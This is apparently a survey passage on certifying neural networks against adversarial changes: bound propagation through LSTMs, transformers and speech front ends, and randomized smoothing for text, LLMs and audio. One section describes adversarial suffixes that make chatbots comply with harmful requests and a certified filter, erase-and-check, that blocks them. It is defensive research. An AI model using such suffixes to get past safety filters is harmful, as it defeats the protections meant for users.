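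For LSTMs, a further obstacle to a certificate is that both methods compute their limits only for the last step in each reading direction. A substitution near the start of a review changes the hidden state and cell state that reach that step, and the limits do not measure by how much. A proof for the whole review would have to carry the limits through every word, and the errors could accumulate as they do in other methods. Computing limits only for the last step probably also explains much of the time saved. Bouri and Saoud needed 25 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with nearly five minutes for IBP.

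They explain their results by saying that attacks have difficulty finding effective changes when a model is less sensitive. That could mean that fewer adversarial examples exist, or that the attacks get less guidance towards the ones that do. Certified accuracies would help tell these explanations apart.

### What a wide gap can mean

For a single input, the ratio between the attack's change and the certified radius combines two errors:

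$$\frac{\text{attack}}{\text{certified}} = \frac{\text{attack}}{\text{true minimum}} \times \frac{\text{true minimum}}{\text{certified}}$$

With a ratio of 12.6, the attack may have found the smallest change that succeeds, in which case the certified radius is 12.6 times too small. The radius may instead be exact and the attack's change 12.6 times too large, or each may be off by a factor of about 3.5.

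On the digit images, loose bounds probably account for much of the gap. When Carlini and Wagner improved their attack on DeepSpeech, the largest change to any sample fell by a factor of about 2.2. An improvement of that size against the 14-frame LSTM would still leave a ratio of about 14. Better verifiers have also closed part of such gaps without changing the model. For example, Lin and colleagues used planes that fit more closely.

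In other cases, the gap is due more to a weak attack than to a loose certificate. HotFlip missed so many adversarial examples for Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained character-level model that even a perfect verifier would have left a 49-point gap between the certified bound and the attack result.

Certified training tightens IBP's bounds and also seems to leave fewer adversarial examples that are hard to find. When the genetic attack succeeded against Jia and colleagues' certified convolutional network, it almost always did so by changing only a couple of words. Errors that needed many simultaneous substitutions, which a search can easily miss, almost disappeared. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the model had been unsure before the attack. It had started with more than 70% confidence in the right answer in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% of the ordinary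 network's errors.

For the LSTM with certified training, the gap is 1.7 points, so the attack missed an adversarial version for at most 1.7% of the reviews, and at most 1.7% were robust but not certified by IBP.

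## Can large models be certified by sampling?

When a verifier carries bounds through an LSTM, the errors build up from word to word. A transformer processes all the words at once, but the errors still build up across its many layers.

### Bounds through a transformer

Each layer of a transformer uses attention to combine information from different words. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every word. It multiplies a word's query by every word's key to get scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. A change to the input can alter the queries, keys and values together, so a verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities, as it does for LSTM gates.

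Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers, CROWN-BaF, in 2020. It bounds each product between two planes. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues followed in 2021 with DeepT, which uses zonotopes. Their paper, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, reports average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. That gain may depend on which version of the earlier method is used. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that DeepT is faster than a fully backward version but does not certify more.

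Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *GaLileo*, tightened the bounds by treating softmax as one function instead of a chain of simpler ones. The table shows average certified $\ell_2$ radii for a change to one word's embedding, on film reviews (SST) and business reviews (Yelp):

| Layers | CROWN-BaF, SST | GaLileo, SST | DeepT, Yelp | GaLileo with zonotopes, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
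| 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Increasing the model's depth from 3 to 12 layers cut the radius GaLileo certified on film reviews by a factor of about 70. As with longer LSTMs, loose bounds explain at least part of the drop. On the 12-layer Yelp model, the zonotope version of GaLileo certified an average radius 2.7 times as large as DeepT's.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improved the planes that bound each product. If two factors $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, the planes $0$ and $x + y - 1$ both stay at or below $xy$. When both factors are 0, the plane $0$ is exact and the other is too low by 1. When both factors are 1, $x + y - 1$ is exact and the plane $0$ is too low by 1. CROWN-BaF always uses the plane $0$ here, whereas the newer method uses a mixture,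 $\alpha(x + y - 1)$, and adjusts $\alpha$ for every product by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The certified radii were about the same as CROWN-BaF's for one-layer models trained on film reviews, but up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models.

These are still small models. Liu and colleagues went up to six layers with vectors of 512 numbers, and also tested TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. Zhang and colleagues reached 12 layers with vectors of the same size, but with unusually small feed-forward parts. They also left out a division that transformers normally perform when rescaling their vectors, because it makes certification harder. Most of this work is on models that classify text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends verification to decoder-only transformers, which generate text, by rewriting them as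 recurrent networks.

Researchers have certified only separate pieces of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies the model's 144 attention heads, which each carry out one attention calculation, separately. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard when the attacker can move the query and keys within boxes, even with only two words. If the query is fixed, or if each word has a list of allowed substitutes, a fast method can find the exact worst case, but only for a single head.

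On these heads, IBP overestimated the worst case by about 6 to 19 times the output's entire possible range. Linear bounds did much better on single heads, but Ataei also tested them on the curved part of a whole layer's response, what remains after subtracting the best straight-line approximation. For that part, the theory predicted bounds too large by a median factor of 140, and the measured looseness followed the predictions closely. A proof for the full model would have to pass through 12 such layers.

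### Voting over random copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box. It needs only the model's answers, so the number of layers makes each answer slower but does not loosen the proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) established the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For an input made of continuous numbers, such as an image or a sound recording, it works like this:

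1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the model, now called the base model, on every copy and count its answers. The most common answer wins.
3. Use the counts to find a lower limit $p_A$ on the winner's true share of the vote and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's. These are the shares that infinitely many copies would give.
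4. Calculate the radius

$$r = \frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. By the theorem, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below $r$ alters the winner.

Suppose $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

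The limits must allow for chance in the sampling. If 930 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, its true share could be below 93%, and the 95% lower limit is about 91.5%. More noise gives a larger radius for the same shares, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers the winner's share. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their models on noisy images. They certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, against changes of $\ell_2$ size below 0.5.

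### Why random samples can prove this

This seems to contradict the earlier point that failed random trials prove nothing about the worst case. Smoothing uses the same kind of sample.

The smoothed model's answer depends on how the votes divide, not on the worst copy. A small change to the input can shift the votes only a little, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from overlapping distributions. Most of the copies that one input produces could easily have come from the other.

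Suppose the input is a single number, 0, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the base model is right on 90% of the noisy copies. The attacker moves the input to 0.3. The base model that is worst for the defender is right on every copy below 0.64 and wrong on every copy above it. All its errors lie in the direction the attacker moves the input, so it is right on 90% of the copies around 0 but only 75% around 0.3. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics proves that no model that is right on 90% of the copies around 0 can do worse around 0.3. The worst model's accuracy falls to 50% only when the attacker moves the input to 0.64, which is the certified radius.

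The same calculation works in any number of dimensions, since only the direction of the attacker's move matters. It also applies to any base model, even one nobody has inspected.

The certificate covers only the vote, not the base model, which may have an adversarial example extremely close to the original input as long as such points are too rare to change the vote. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the vote every time, which means running the model many times per input. The certificate also has a stated probability of being wrong, because an unlucky sample can make the winner's share look larger than it is. Cohen and colleagues set this probability at 0.1% per input. When the vote is too close, the procedure returns no answer.

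The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all $n$ copies agree, the winner's true share is at least $d^{1/n}$ with confidence $1 - d$. With $d = 0.001$ and $s = 0.5$, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives a radius of 1.23, and one of 100,000 copies gives 1.91. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, with minimal loss.

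### Certificates for changed words

Gaussian noise does not turn one word into another, so text versions alter the words themselves at random. The argument is the same. If the original and the altered text can produce the same random copy in all but a share $\Delta$ of cases, no answer's share of the vote can differ by more than $\Delta$ between them. With two classes, the answer is safe if

$$p_A - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

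With more classes, it is enough for the winner to lead every other class by more than $2\Delta$.

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies against synonym substitution. It replaces every word with one drawn at random from that word's list of similar words. Synonyms have overlapping lists, so "terrible" and "horrific" often lead to the same replacement. Suppose each list has ten words and two synonyms share eight of them. Swapping one word for its synonym then gives $\Delta = 0.2$, two such swaps give $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.488. If the winner has at least 95% of the vote, SAFER can certify two swaps but not three. It can certify more swaps when the lists overlap more.

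The certificate holds only for the synonyms on the list, and an attacker may use others.

RanMASK (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) drops the list and limits only the number of changed words. It hides most of the words in each copy behind a mask and asks the model to classify what is left. If the mask covers every word that the attacker changed, the copy looks exactly the same as one made from the original text. For a text of $n$ words of which each copy keeps $s$, changing $d$ words gives

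$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

The fraction is the probability that the $s$ words kept include none of the $d$ changed words. For a 40-word text with four words kept, it is 0.90 for one changed word, 0.57 for five and 0.51 for six. A winner with 95% of the vote would keep at least 52% after five words are changed, but could fall to 46% after six. The certificate therefore covers any change to up to five words.

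The drawback is that the model has to recognise the subject or sentiment of a text from a tenth of its words. This is often possible for news articles, where almost any four words may show that the subject is sport. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the news articles they tested against changes to five words. For short film-review sentences, whose sentiment may depend on a single adjective, they could certify more than half only against changes to two words.

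### Insertions, deletions and reordering

Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts all the original words by one position. A method that compares texts position by position counts this as a change to nearly every word, so its certificate is useless against such simple edits. Text-CRS (2023) certifies against four operations: substituting synonyms, reordering words, inserting words and deleting words. It uses a different kind of noise for each, such as removing words at random for deletion and shuffling them for reordering.

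Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. CERT-ED (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies a radius in edit distance by deleting each word in a copy of the text independently with probability $p$.

Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all $r$ of the original words, and what is left is a random copy of the words that the two texts share. The same happens with the altered text. The two texts therefore produce the same copies in at least a share $p^r$ of cases, so $\Delta = 1 - p^r$. With two classes, the answer is safe if

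$$p_A - 1 + p^r > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Because a replacement is in effect an insertion and a deletion at once, it does more harm than either alone, so the bound covers any mixture of $r$ edits.

With $p = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.95$, five edits leave the correct answer with at least $0.95 - 1 + 0.59 = 54\%$ of the vote. With six edits, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, so the certified radius is 5. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius could not exceed 6, because $0.9^7$ is less than one half. A lower deletion rate would make the copies easier to read, but at $p = 0.5$ even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify one edit.

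A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a copy of a 200-word review keeps about 20 words, which may be enough to classify it. A copy of a 10-word sentence keeps one word on average, and about 35% of the copies are empty. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore adapts the deletion rate to the input. This complicates the proof, because an edit that changes the length of the text may also change the deletion rate, and the bound has to hold for both rates.

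### Certificates for large language models

Since smoothing needs only answers, it can be applied to a language model that the researcher can reach only through a company's interface. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, did this with GPT-3.5. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model shortens the text to its most important words.
2. The program masks some of these words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms. It makes 1,000 copies in this way.
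3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 answers each remaining copy, and the program calculates a radius from the votes using RanMASK's $\Delta$, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The claim is that changing up to that number of words does not alter the winning answer, with an error probability of 5% per text. Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 examples from each of three collections: sentences from film reviews, news articles, and maths problems from GSM8K. They compared their method with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, which has a language model fill in the masked words, and gave both the same shortened texts. These are the average radii, in words:

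| Method | Film reviews | News | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The radii are small, and there are reasons to doubt that CluCERT proves even these. RanMASK's argument works because the original and altered texts become identical once the changed words are masked. SelfDenoise can preserve this property, since its language model receives only the masked text. CluCERT instead looks up synonyms of the word under the mask. If the attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", CluCERT may fill the gap with "considerate" in the original text and "courteous" in the altered one. The copies then differ even though the mask covered the change, and the formula for $\Delta$ no longer applies.

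Grouping the copies causes a similar problem. The theorem limits how far the votes across all the copies can shift, but the program computes the radius from the votes in the largest group. An altered text could have a different largest group, and the proof does not limit how much that would change the result.

The shortening stage weakens the guarantee for all three methods. Their radii measure the number of changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text. One new word in the full text could lead the language model to keep different parts of it, which might change several words of the shortened text.

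The error probability of 5% per text is also fairly high, since up to 100 of 2,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Certification takes considerable computation too, because 1,000 copies of each text makes two million copies per collection, although the program discards some before they reach GPT-3.5.

The maths problems show that a larger radius is not always better. A limit on the number of changed words allows any replacement, including a different number. If someone changes 12 apples to 15 in a problem, the right answer usually changes, but a model certified for one changed word would still give the old answer.

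All these methods need answers that can be counted, such as "positive" or "42", but a chatbot rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second classifier to sort the outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and take the vote over those categories. The certificate then depends on how often this classifier makes mistakes, and the theory allows for mistakes only if their rate has a known limit.

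### Checking every erasure instead of sampling

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a different part of the system, a safety filter placed in front of the chatbot. Chatbots often refuse harmful requests, but attackers have found strings of apparently meaningless text that make them comply when added to the end of the request. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens (words or pieces of words) one by one from the end of the prompt and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

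Suppose the filter classifies a certain request as harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix of 15 tokens. After 15 erasures, the filter receives exactly the original request and rejects it. A procedure that erases up to 20 tokens therefore blocks this request with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The proof needs no random sampling and has no error probability, provided that the filter always gives the same answer to the same text.

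With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. It let through 94% of safe prompts. Each decision takes at most 21 runs of the filter, far fewer than the 1,000 copies in CluCERT.

The guarantee is only that a suffix cannot hide a harmful request that the filter would otherwise recognise. It does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without a suffix, and it does not protect safe prompts from rejection. The procedure rejects a safe prompt if the filter wrongly objects to any shortened version, so longer erasures tend to cause more false alarms.

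Erasing from the end requires few runs of the filter because there is only one way to do it for each length. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of positions. For a 40-token prompt, that takes 10,701 runs with up to three inserted tokens and about 4.6 million with up to six.

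## Can a speech system be certified from the waveform onwards?

Most certificates described so far cover changes to the numbers that a network receives, such as pixels or word embeddings. In most speech systems, the network receives spectral features, which a separate program called the front end computes from the waveform. A limit on changes to these features therefore does not directly limit changes to the sound.

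Suppose a frequency has an amplitude of 0.01 during a pause and 10 during a vowel, and the attacker raises both by 0.1. The logarithm of the energy rises by 4.8 in the pause and by 0.02 in the vowel. A ball of features large enough to cover the change in the pause would also allow much larger changes to the vowel than the attacker made. The ball would also contain many points that match no sound, because neighbouring frames often overlap and share samples.

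### Where the bounds widen

PROVER, the LSTM verifier from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, starts from the waveform. The attacker may change every sample by up to a limit in decibels, on the scale that Carlini and Wagner used for their attacks. PROVER then carries linear bounds through a front end with four stages:

1. Pre-emphasis subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, a window fades out the edges of each frame, and a Fourier transform computes two numbers for each frequency. These steps are all weighted sums, so the program combines them into one matrix.
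2. The front end squares every number.
3. It adds up the squares to get the energy at each frequency and groups the frequencies into mel bands. These are weighted sums again.
4. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

The weighted sums widen the ranges without loosening the bounds. For example, if every sample can move by up to 1, a pre-emphasised sample can move by up to 1.97. Linear bounds express each result in terms of the original samples, so they account for many results depending on the same samples.

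Squaring is the first step that loses precision. If a number $y$ from the Fourier transform lies between 9 and 11, PROVER uses the bounds

$$20y - 100 \;\le\; y^2 \;\le\; 20y - 99$$

The gap between these lines is 1, the square of half the range's width, so doubling the width quadruples the gap. Plain intervals would give only the limits 81 and 121 for $y^2$, without recording how it depends on $y$.

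PROVER also encloses the logarithm between two straight lines, one joining the ends of the curve and one touching it at the middle of the range. This is difficult for quiet sounds. The logarithm of $y^2$ changes by 0.40 as $y$ goes from 9 to 11, but by 3.2 as $y$ goes from 0.5 to 2.5, an equally wide range. If the attacker can remove all the energy in a band, the logarithm has no lower limit.

Even when the energy is never zero, a loose lower bound on the square can be negative, and then its logarithm is undefined. For $y$ between 0.5 and 2.5, the usual linear lower bound on $y^2$ is $3y - 2.25$, which is negative at $y = 0.5$. PROVER instead uses a line close to $2y - 1$ that stays just above zero at $y = 0.5$.

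Keeping these links between quantities lets PROVER certify many more spoken digits. When its developers replaced the lines for squares and logarithms with plain intervals, the share it could certify fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

### How PROVER bounds the LSTM

After the front end, PROVER has to enclose the products of LSTM gates between planes, as POPQORN does. PROVER samples 100 points in the range of the two inputs and uses linear programming to find the plane that fits most closely under the surface at those points. The linear program has only three unknowns, so solving it is fast.

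PROVER then corrects for any places between the sampled points where the plane crosses the surface. The worst crossing can occur only at a corner of the range, at certain points on its edges, or at an interior point where the plane and the surface have the same slope. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, finding the interior points requires solving a single fourth-degree equation. PROVER checks all these points and shifts the plane by exactly the amount needed to make it sound.

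The plane that fits one surface most closely may not be the best for the whole proof, so PROVER computes four more planes for each bound, using samples from the triangles formed by the rectangle's diagonals. Any weighted average of planes that lie below a surface also lies below it, so the proof stays valid when the weights change. PROVER adjusts them by gradient descent to increase the guaranteed lead of the correct class over each wrong class, and stops when the lead is positive. In a small example from the paper, single planes guarantee only that the lead is at least −0.11, while weighted averages raise this bound to 0.01, which completes the proof.

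### What PROVER certified

The first speech test used recordings of six speakers saying digits. The model had a layer of 40 ReLUs followed by two LSTM layers with 32 units each, and classified 83.6% of recordings correctly. PROVER's developers tried to certify 100 correctly classified recordings at each decibel limit. The version with single planes certified 86% at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. At −70 dB, weighted averages certified about twice as many recordings as single planes.

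The second test used Speech Commands, a collection of single spoken words in 35 classes. The model had two LSTM layers with 50 units each and an accuracy of 80%. With weighted averages, PROVER certified 75% of the recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Certification took longer than for digits because the correct word has to score higher than 34 others.

These limits are very small. Samples in a 16-bit recording are whole numbers no larger than 32,767, so a change at −100 dB is at most a third of one step. An attacker who has to save the result as a 16-bit file cannot make such a change. At −70 dB, the attacker can move each sample by up to 10 steps in the loudest possible recording. Carlini and Wagner's quieter attacks on DeepSpeech averaged −38 dB, but DeepSpeech is a different model with a harder task, so the difference does not measure how loose PROVER's bounds are.

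POPQORN was too slow for these speech models, so PROVER's developers compared the two verifiers on ten handwritten digits, using an LSTM with seven frames. Both versions of PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN in every frame. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image for changes to the first frame, the slowest case. PROVER took 348 seconds with weighted averages and 65 seconds with single planes.

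A further test on digit images let the attacker change every pixel by 0.01. All the LSTMs in this table have 32 units per layer:

| Frames | LSTM layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, weighted averages | Seconds, weighted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Single planes alone would have made deeper models seem more fragile. The weighted averages prove that the three-layer model was robust on about 30 of every 100 images, even though single planes could not certify them.

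Later work uses other shapes for the bounds. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) uses star sets, which are like zonotopes but allow extra linear constraints on the shared symbols.

### Adding noise to the sound or to the features

Randomized smoothing avoids having to bound the front end. If researchers add the noise to the waveform, the front end is part of the black box, so its squares and logarithms do not loosen the certificate. But if they add the noise to the features instead, the certificate covers only changes to the features.

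Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, compared these choices using a convolutional network that computes log-mel features. They tested it on 12 classes from Speech Commands and on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The table shows the share of clips that the smoothed model classified correctly with a certified radius above zero:

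| Where the noise goes | Noise level | Speech Commands | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 68.70% |
| Waveform, then clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.0025 | 80.05% | 53.70% |
| Waveform | 0.02 | 92.10% | 65.53% |
| Log-mel features | 0.02 | 91.59% | 68.42% |

Certificates from adding noise to the features and to the waveform cover different sets of changes, and noise of 0.02 in log-scaled features is not equivalent to noise of 0.02 in a sound wave. The results on ESC-50, where feature noise seems better than waveform noise at the same level, are therefore not directly comparable.

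The certified radius can also be misleading when noise is added to the waveform. At a noise level of 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 on both Speech Commands and ESC-50. That is the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can prove, so every copy of a typical clip must have received the same answer. However, the radius was 84 dB below the recording on Speech Commands and 91 dB below it on ESC-50. The 7 dB difference is because ESC-50 clips last five seconds instead of one, so they contain five times as much energy at the same average loudness.

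The theorem still holds if the waveform is clipped after noise is added, but the certificate then applies to a model that includes the clipping. On Speech Commands, clipping and noise together altered the signal about 270 times as much as the noise alone. The reported figures imply that the recordings had a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 1, so clipping probably cut off many of their own peaks. It would distort recordings much less if they were already scaled to between −1 and 1.

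Park and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they certify, where they add the noise, how they set the volume, and what processing follows the noise. Researchers should also give the radius both as a raw number and relative to the recording.

An $\ell_2$ certificate can be converted into an $\ell_\infty$ one by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of samples. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) therefore goes too far in describing smoothing as not certifiable for norms other than $\ell_2$, although the converted limits are small. For one second of speech at the higher noise level, the median radius of 0.064 allows every sample to change by up to 0.0005. If the loudest sample is five times the RMS amplitude, this limit is about −80 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale. That is ten times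 as large as the −100 dB change for which PROVER certified 46% of recordings. But Park and colleagues' model had fewer classes than PROVER's, and its guarantee holds only for a vote over many noisy copies of the recording.

### Recognising a speaker

Smoothing can also protect systems that identify people by their voices. In an early example, *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) applied it to the part of such a system that classifies the speaker's gender.

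In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues certified models that turn a recording into an embedding, a vector that represents the voice. The system stores an average embedding for each enrolled speaker and identifies the speaker in a new recording by finding the closest stored embedding. Adding a speaker requires only a few recordings and no retraining.

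The smoothed model averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let $g$ be this average, $c_1$ the closest speaker's stored vector, $c_2$ the next closest, and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise. The certified $\ell_2$ radius is

$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi), \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g \cdot (c_1 - c_2)}{2\,\|c_1 - c_2\|_2}$$

The number $\phi$ takes the place of the winner's share of the vote. With $c_1 = (1, 0)$, $c_2 = (0, 1)$, $g = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $s = 0.01$, $\phi$ is 0.71 and the radius is 0.0056. Even if $g$ matched $c_1$ exactly, the radius would be only 0.0105.

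Korzh and colleagues tested two models on three-second recordings of 118 speakers from VoxCeleb, with 1,118 speakers enrolled and up to 100,000 noisy copies per estimate. Without smoothing, the models identified 88.3% and 95.0% of recordings correctly. Certification took about 30 seconds for the first model and 120 seconds for the second. At the standard noise level, their graphs of certified accuracy extend only to radii of about 0.004 or 0.005. If samples lie between −1 and 1, a change of size 0.004 can move about a third of the samples by one 16-bit step each.

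Accuracy under attack was much higher than certified accuracy, but Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might bring the two closer together.

The certificates are also less reliable than they seem. The method estimates the distance to every enrolled speaker and allows a 0.1% chance of error for each estimate. With 1,118 speakers, Korzh and colleagues' formula gives a total error probability of $1 - 0.999^{1{,}119} \approx 67\%$. The true error rate is probably much lower because the estimates are cautious. Reducing the total to 0.1% would widen the margins of error by about 40% for the same number of copies.

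Each certificate covers noise added to one recording, not a new recording of the same person or a deepfake. The method also cannot certify systems that check whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

### Detecting synthetic voices

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, tested a synthetic speech detector built on wav2vec 2.0. Their method puts an upper limit on how often the detector errs when a recording is randomly altered. That limit was 1% or lower for 99% of recordings after mild filtering, but for only about 37 to 39% with background noise and 9% with room echoes.

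The researchers also estimated how often the detector would accept speech from particular generators as human. Before extra training, the upper limits on this rate ranged from about 14% to 52%.

These are useful estimates of reliability in ordinary use, but they are not certificates in the sense used here. If 1% of filter settings fool the detector, an attacker can choose one of those settings every time.

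### What would a certificate for a transcript prove?

Ko and colleagues avoided this question by limiting POPQORN to classifiers. A certificate could require the transcript to stay exactly the same, but then one changed letter would count as a failure.

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, allow a limited word error rate instead. They choose a reference transcript $t$ and a threshold $k$, then classify each output as close enough to $t$ or not. This leaves two classes, so the smoothing theorem applies. Let $f$ be the recogniser, $z$ random noise with standard deviation $s$, and WER the word error rate. If

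$$P\big[\text{WER}(f(x+z),\, t) < k\big] \ge p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

then for every change $\delta$ with an $\ell_2$ norm below $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$,

$$P\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\delta+z),\, t) < k\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.0128. If $t$ has 20 words and $k$ is 15%, more than half of the noisy copies will produce transcripts with at most two word errors, whatever the attacker does within that radius. The attacker therefore could not make most copies produce an unrelated command. But one of those errors could be a missing "not", and $t$ may itself be wrong if it comes from the recogniser.

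The theorem also applies to the transcripts of single noisy copies, so it does not directly limit the errors in the combined transcript that the user receives. Olivier and Raj could not choose the most common transcript, because 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different ones. They instead used ROVER, a program that aligns the transcripts and votes on each word.

Olivier and Raj computed no certificates, because they estimated that each sentence would need tens of thousands of runs. Their evidence of robustness comes instead from attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The table shows word error rates for DeepSpeech 2 with and without the defence, which includes training on noisy speech and ROVER voting over 16 copies. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter attack.

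| System | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 15 dB | Ratio needed for targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Noise level 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 100% | 14 dB |
| Noise level 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 100% | 8 dB |

The attacks were adaptive and averaged gradients over 16 noisy copies. At 35 dB and a noise level of 0.02, this raised the error rate from 29% to 34%. A better attack might raise it further.

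A certificate may need fewer runs than Olivier and Raj expected. If 1,000 noisy copies all produced transcripts close enough to $t$, the certified radius would be about 0.025 at a noise level of 0.01, with a 0.1% chance of error. But 1,000 runs is still a lot of computation for one sentence, and the radius is small.

Nobody appears to have certified the transcripts of Whisper or any other current recogniser. The closest recent work concerns models that hold spoken conversations. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) adds noise to a model's internal representation of sound and certifies a radius of 0.616 there. That radius corresponds to an input change of only about −26 dB, while the attacks in the same study range from −20 to 0 dB. Tests suggest that the model resists these louder attacks, but the certificate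 does not cover them.

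## What does a certificate leave unproved?

A certificate covers only a stated set of perturbations, and attackers don't have to stay inside it. Jia and colleagues, for example, took substitutes from lists of similar words, and 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary had no substitutes. Their certificates don't cover any change to those words, or a misspelling or added sentence.

The words that decide sentiment seem better covered, since "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" all have substitutes. But Jia and colleagues shortened the lists again at test time by dropping any substitute that made the text much less likely under a language model. This keeps the altered reviews natural, though a spammer who only has to get past an automatic filter could still use the dropped substitutes.

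Researchers can enlarge the set by adding words to the lists and recomputing the certificates, or by using a method that covers inserted and deleted words. According to Jia and colleagues, IBP could in principle handle typing errors too, although these produce more versions of each word. Every addition makes the proof harder, because the limits have to enclose more versions of the text.

### Attacks on several frames at once

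*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier certificates for recurrent networks have a serious gap because they cover only an attacker who changes one frame, while most real attacks keep changing words until the model errs.

A model can be certified against a change to any one word and still fail when many words change. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 on a ten-word text, and changing any one word lowers the lead by at most 0.2. A certificate for one changed word is valid because the lead stays at 0.8 or more. But if the effects add up, changing all ten words could lower the lead by 2.0 and flip the answer.

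RNN-Guard is not the first certified defence against changes to many frames, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first. Their claim about earlier work holds for Cert-RNN, which Du and colleagues tested by changing one frame at a time. But Ko and colleagues had already certified their digit-image networks against changes to every frame at once, and Jia and colleagues had certified LSTMs against substitutions at every position.

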